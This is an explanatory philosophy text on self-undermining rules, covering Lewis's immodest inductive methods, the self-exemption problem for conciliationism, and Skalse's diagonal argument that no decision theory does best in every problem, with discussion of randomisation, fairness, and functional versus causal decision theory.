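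Lewis argued that we should trust only immodest methods, meaning those whose own estimates rank no rival as more accurate. Anyone who trusted a method whose estimates ranked a rival higher would have to switch to the rival, and would have to switch again if the rival's estimates favored another method. Immodesty is therefore necessary for stable trust. Lewis showed that it is not sufficient with Stephen Barker's example of a fortune-teller who, when asked whether crystal-gazing is reliable, looks into her crystal ball and sees that it is.

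The number of methods that pass the test depends on how we measure accuracy. Suppose Ana gives rain a probability of 70% and measures errors by their squares. If she keeps her forecast, she expects an error of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Changing it to 90% would raise the expected error to 0.25, and no other forecast gives a lower expected error than 70%. But if she measures errors without squaring them, she expects an error of 0.42 from her own forecast and only 0.30 from a forecast of 100%, so she should replace her probabilities, judging by those same probabilities.

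Lewis applied the test to a family of methods that Rudolf Carnap had studied. Each method adds λ imaginary observations to the real ones and divides them equally among the possible kinds. With two kinds and λ = 2, this is Laplace's rule. If Ana's first draw from a bag of red and blue marbles is red, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 2/3 that her next draw is red. With λ = 0, the probability is 1.

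Lewis used one of Carnap's measures of accuracy to calculate that exactly one of these methods is immodest on any given sample. But if the sample is empty or contains only one kind of thing, that method is the one with λ = 0, which makes Ana certain after a single marble. Lewis thought this was plainly unreasonable. He kept the requirement of immodesty and suggested changing the measure of accuracy or considering more methods.

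A critic replied that Lewis had set up his equations wrongly, and that all the admissible methods in the family are immodest. If so, the test can't help anyone choose between them. In *Spielman and Lewis on Inductive Immodesty* (1974), Lewis again described immodesty as a condition of stable trust.

This weakens Elga's argument. It may explain why a method can exempt itself, but many methods can, including bad ones. Cleo's stubborn view passes the test easily because, on that view, disagreement never counts against anything.

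### Is the exemption arbitrary?

Brian Weatherson took the problem as support for views that never require compromise, such as the *right-reasons view*, which says that people should believe whatever their original evidence supports, even if a peer disagrees. Someone who holds this view for good reasons can keep it when others reject it, without making a special exception for it. Weatherson also pointed out that it would be strange to apply conciliationism seriously to the debate about it, because philosophers would first have to find out whether their opponents were really their peers, perhaps by comparing grades and citation counts.

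Elga answers that the exception needs no special justification, because every fundamental method has to make one. But conciliationism may not be fundamental in his sense. Philosophers defend their views on disagreement with arguments, and they assess those arguments by other standards. If Ana's fundamental method is to follow whichever view on disagreement has the best arguments, she can switch views without contradicting that method.

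Another objection is that Ana can doubt a rule and still follow it. She could suspend judgment about whether conciliationism is correct and go on meeting people halfway about the weather. She can do both, unlike buying only toaster X and only toaster Y. Elga thinks that if she changes her mind about how to respond to disagreement, she should also respond differently, at least a little. So his argument succeeds only if doubts about a rule have to affect how one applies it.

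John Pittard defends the exemption differently. According to Blessenohl's *Self-Exempting Conciliationism is Arbitrary*, Pittard argues that people should be conciliatory because they should defer to their peers, and that this reason applies to ordinary disagreements but not to disagreements about disagreement. The case of Cleo suggests why. Cleo thinks people should stand firm, so if Ana gives up half her confidence in conciliationism because Cleo disagrees, she moves towards Cleo's conclusion by doing something Cleo considers a mistake. Blessenohl argues that neither Elga's defence nor Pittard's succeeds, and that the exemption remains arbitrary.

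David Christensen accepts that conciliationism can undermine itself but denies that this makes it false. He compares it with a much weaker rule, that someone who has thought about a question for ten minutes shouldn't keep their answer if many better-informed people have studied the question for years and all independently reject that answer. If many such people rejected the rule itself, it would require someone who had thought about it for only ten minutes to give it up. Yet hardly anyone would conclude from this that the rule was wrong. Christensen thinks the ideals of rationality conflict in such cases, so even someone who reasons as well as possible has to violate one of them.

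A drawback of his reply is that a rule can be correct even though people who follow it should sometimes stop believing it. Elga avoids this result but has to justify the exemption. *More hope for conciliationism* (2025) defends conciliationism but acknowledges that the view has had a largely negative reception.

### A problem for every rule of choice

A decision rule can be judged by how well its followers do. Ideally, people who followed the best rule would do at least as well as everyone else in every problem. Skalse (2021) argues in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* that no rule can achieve this.

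Take any rule R that always permits at least one option. Ana can take either a transparent box or an opaque box, but not both. The transparent box contains $1,000. The person who sets up the game works out what R permits in this game. If R permits taking the opaque box, they leave it empty. Otherwise, they put $2,000 inside. Ana knows all this.

| R permits | Opaque box contains | R's followers get | A rival rule could get |
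|---|---|---|---|
| only the transparent box | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| only the opaque box | nothing | nothing | $1,000 |
| either box | nothing | $1,000 or nothing | $1,000 |

In the first two rows, a rival does better by doing the opposite of what R requires. In the third, a rival that always takes the transparent box never does worse than R's followers and sometimes does better. If R is deterministic, meaning it picks exactly one option, only the first two rows apply, so some rival always does strictly better.

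This is a diagonal argument, since each rule's followers lose in the problem built from that rule. Adding an exception doesn't help. A modified rule, R+, could match R in every other problem but recommend taking the opaque box in this one. Followers of R+ would win in R's problem, but Skalse points out that we can build the same kind of problem from R+. If a rule's advice depends on what its followers initially believe, we can include those beliefs in the description of the problem. The argument doesn't apply to a rule that sometimes permits no option, but such a rule leaves its followers without advice in those cases.

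One might object that the rival wins only because it has more time to think, since it has to work out what R does and then do something else, as Scriven's contrary agent does. If R could prove that the opaque box contained $2,000, it would take that box, and then the box would be empty. So if R's proof system is consistent, R can't prove this in time, even though an outsider can know it.

*Modal UDT* is a version of updateless decision theory in which a program searches for proofs about what each action leads to. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* covers problems in which the program's logic can prove that the program's payoff depends only on its action. In any such problem, modal UDT does at least as well as a given rival if its logic can also prove what the rival does and what payoff the rival gets. Missing facts can be added as axioms, but this creates a new version of the program,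 and there is another problem in which that version does worse than a rival.

### What changes if the rule can randomise?

Randomising doesn't help in Skalse's game, because the opaque box is empty if R permits any chance of taking it. In a less abrupt version of the game, R takes the opaque box with probability q, and the organisers use a separate random draw to put $2,000 in it with probability 1 − q. This gives the following averages.

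| Probability q that R takes the opaque box | Average contents of that box | R's followers get | The best rival gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| 1/4 | $1,500 | $1,125 | $1,500 |
| 1/2 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 1 | $0 | $0 | $1,000 |

At q = 1/2 the boxes are worth the same on average, so no rival can earn more than R's followers. As with the helper H and the reflective oracle, randomising works here because the payoffs change continuously with the probability. But R's followers would earn more at q = 1/4, even though a rival would then earn more than they do. So a designer has to decide whether R's followers should earn as much as possible or never earn less than a rival.

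If the payoffs can jump, randomising is no longer enough. Suppose there are ten boxes, and the organisers put $1 million in the one that R is least likely to take, choosing the lowest-numbered box if there is a tie. R does best by taking each box with probability 1/10, which gives its followers $100,000 on average. A rival who works this out takes the first box and gets $1 million.

The rival's advantage depends on the rule for ties. If the organisers broke ties by an unpredictable draw, everyone would have a 1/10 chance. Everyone would also have at most a 1/10 chance if the organisers predicted each player separately instead of always predicting R, because the rival would then face the same difficulty as R. So allowing rules to randomise removes some of the bad problems, but still no rule does best in all of them.

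### Copying the agent who earns most

One proposal, from an online forum, is to define the best choice by ranking all possible agents. In its example, every agent who chooses option 1 receives $1,000,000 and every agent who chooses option 2 receives $1,000. The decider, D, finds the agent who receives the most and makes the same choice. We can easily prove that D chooses option 1, even without knowing which agent ranked first.

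D is also a possible agent, so D's rule seems to depend on D's own choice. To see when this causes trouble, suppose the transparent box contains $1,000 and the opaque box $2,000, whatever anyone does.

| The other agents | Is D in the range? | What can D consistently choose? |
|---|---|---|
| some take each box | yes or no | the opaque box |
| all take the transparent box | no | the transparent box |
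| all take the transparent box | yes | either box |
| there are none | yes | either box |

In the first row, including D makes no difference. If D took the transparent box, someone else would earn more, and D would have to copy that agent. In the third row, D could take the opaque box, come first in the ranking and then correctly copy itself. The rule allows this but doesn't require it. In the last row, D copies itself whatever it does.

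If the range includes all possible agents, each box is taken by some agent, so only the first row applies. Including D is then consistent, but ranking the agents achieves nothing that D couldn't achieve by comparing the payoffs of the two boxes.

The proposal fails in Skalse's game if the organisers use D's rule as R. If D takes the transparent box, the opaque box contains $2,000 and the top earners take it, so D should have taken it too. If D takes the opaque box, that box is empty and the top earners take the transparent one, so neither choice is consistent. Excluding D from the range doesn't help, because the other agents' earnings still depend on what D does. The self-reference is in the payoffs, so we would have to remove it there.

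Copying a winner's action may also fail to bring the same reward. Suppose a rich eccentric gives $1,000,000 to anyone who doesn't use D's rule. D can do exactly what a winner does and still get nothing. The proposal must therefore restrict the problems it covers.

### Which problems are fair?

The standard is usually restricted to *fair* problems, where payoffs depend on what agents do and not on which rule they use to decide. A narrow version of fairness requires that any two agents who do the same thing get the same payoff.

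Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use a wider version to defend *functional decision theory*, which recommends that agents choose as if they were setting the output of their own decision procedure. They also count problems as fair when the payoffs depend on predictions of the agent's actions. In their view Newcomb's problem is fair, because the payoff doesn't depend on why people take one box. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* similarly allows predictors to simulate what agents will do, but not to find out which decision theory they use.

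| Problem | Fair on the narrow version? | Fair on the wider version? |
|---|---|---|
| choosing between $5 and $10 | yes | yes |
| Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor | yes | yes |
| Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 99% of the time | no | yes |
| $1,000,000 for anyone who doesn't use rule R | no | no |
| Skalse's game | yes | yes |

The third row differs because two people who both take one box can get different amounts if the predictor is wrong about one of them. If we compare average payoffs instead, the narrow version may allow this problem too.

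The wider version makes a practical difference in a blackmail case that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss. A blackmailer threatens to release information that would cost the victim $1,000,000 unless the victim pays her $1,000. She writes only to people she predicts will pay. If she mistakenly targets 0.09% of the people who would refuse, they lose $900 on average, while people who would pay lose $1,000. Under functional decision theory, even someone who already has the letter should therefore refuse. A critic can reply that this person knows the blackmailer has made a mistake, and that refusing will now cost them $1,000,000.

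The last row of the table shows that neither version guarantees a best rule. Once the boxes are ready in Skalse's game, they are the same for everyone, and the result depends only on which box a player takes. The organisers don't have to know which rule the player follows.

### Does each side draw the line to suit its own theory?

*Causal decision theory* judges actions only by what they cause, so it recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Like Lewis, its defenders usually answer that the problem rewards irrationality, a reply Spohn came to find self-pitying. Wolfgang Schwarz thinks taking both boxes is rational even in a version where both are transparent, although most people who do so get only $1,000. He rejects measuring the rationality of behaviour by how well it turns out for the agent.

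Causal theorists can't exclude Newcomb's problem just by requiring that payoffs depend on actions, since the version with a perfect predictor meets that condition. James Joyce suggested discounting the results for a different reason. People who take one box usually have a full opaque box in front of them and people who take both usually don't, so the two groups have different options and comparing their winnings doesn't show who chose better. Comparing only people with the same options has some independent appeal, but it also excludes exactly the comparisons in which causal decision theory does worse.

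Causal theorists can't explain away every loss in this way, because in Skalse's game all players have the same boxes in front of them.

The wider version has a similar weakness. Suppose everyone who uses rule R takes both boxes, and everyone else takes one. A perfect predictor who rewards people for taking one box then pays the same people as an eccentric who rewards people for not using R. Yudkowsky and Soares count only the first problem as fair. They can say that an R-user who took one box would have received the million from the predictor but not from the eccentric. But if R never permits taking one box, this difference depends on an event that cannot happen while the person follows R. Causal theorists and functional theorists disagree about how to reason in such cases.

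Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss a problem that punishes anyone who acts like a copy of a functional decision theorist. As in Skalse's game, such a theorist loses while others can win, and the payoff depends only on the player's action. They call the problem intuitively unfair, although their informal definition of fairness doesn't exclude it. They suggest comparing a functional theorist's result in this problem with a causal theorist's result in a matching problem that punishes causal theorists, but they admit they have no general method for finding the matching problem. So the charge that they distinguish fair from unfair problems to suit their own theory has some force.

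In Skalse's game, at least, we can easily find the matching version of the game for another rule by replacing R with that rule. We can then compare how each rule does in its own version. A rule that takes the transparent box gets $1,000, and a rule that takes the opaque box gets nothing, so the best deterministic rules take the transparent box. Skalse considers a defence of this kind, on which R is right to take the transparent box even though a rival could get $2,000 by taking the opaque box. But the rival isn't wrong to do so, so the right choice seems to depend on which rule a person already follows.

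Perhaps R's followers and the rival's followers are not facing the same problem. If they know which rules they use, they can predict their own choices, so they assign different probabilities to the possible situations. Skalse notes that if problems count as the same only when agents have the same beliefs, R has not lost to a rival in the same problem. But this requirement would also rule out comparing people who take one box with people who take both in Newcomb's problem, if they can predict their own choices, and functional decision theorists would then lose one of their main arguments.

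We could also stop looking for a class of fair problems and judge a rule by its average result, weighting each problem by how likely agents are to face it. A rule that loses in one problem in a thousand may still do better on average than any available rival. A single example could then no longer refute the rule, but we would have to give up the claim that it is best for every agent everywhere.
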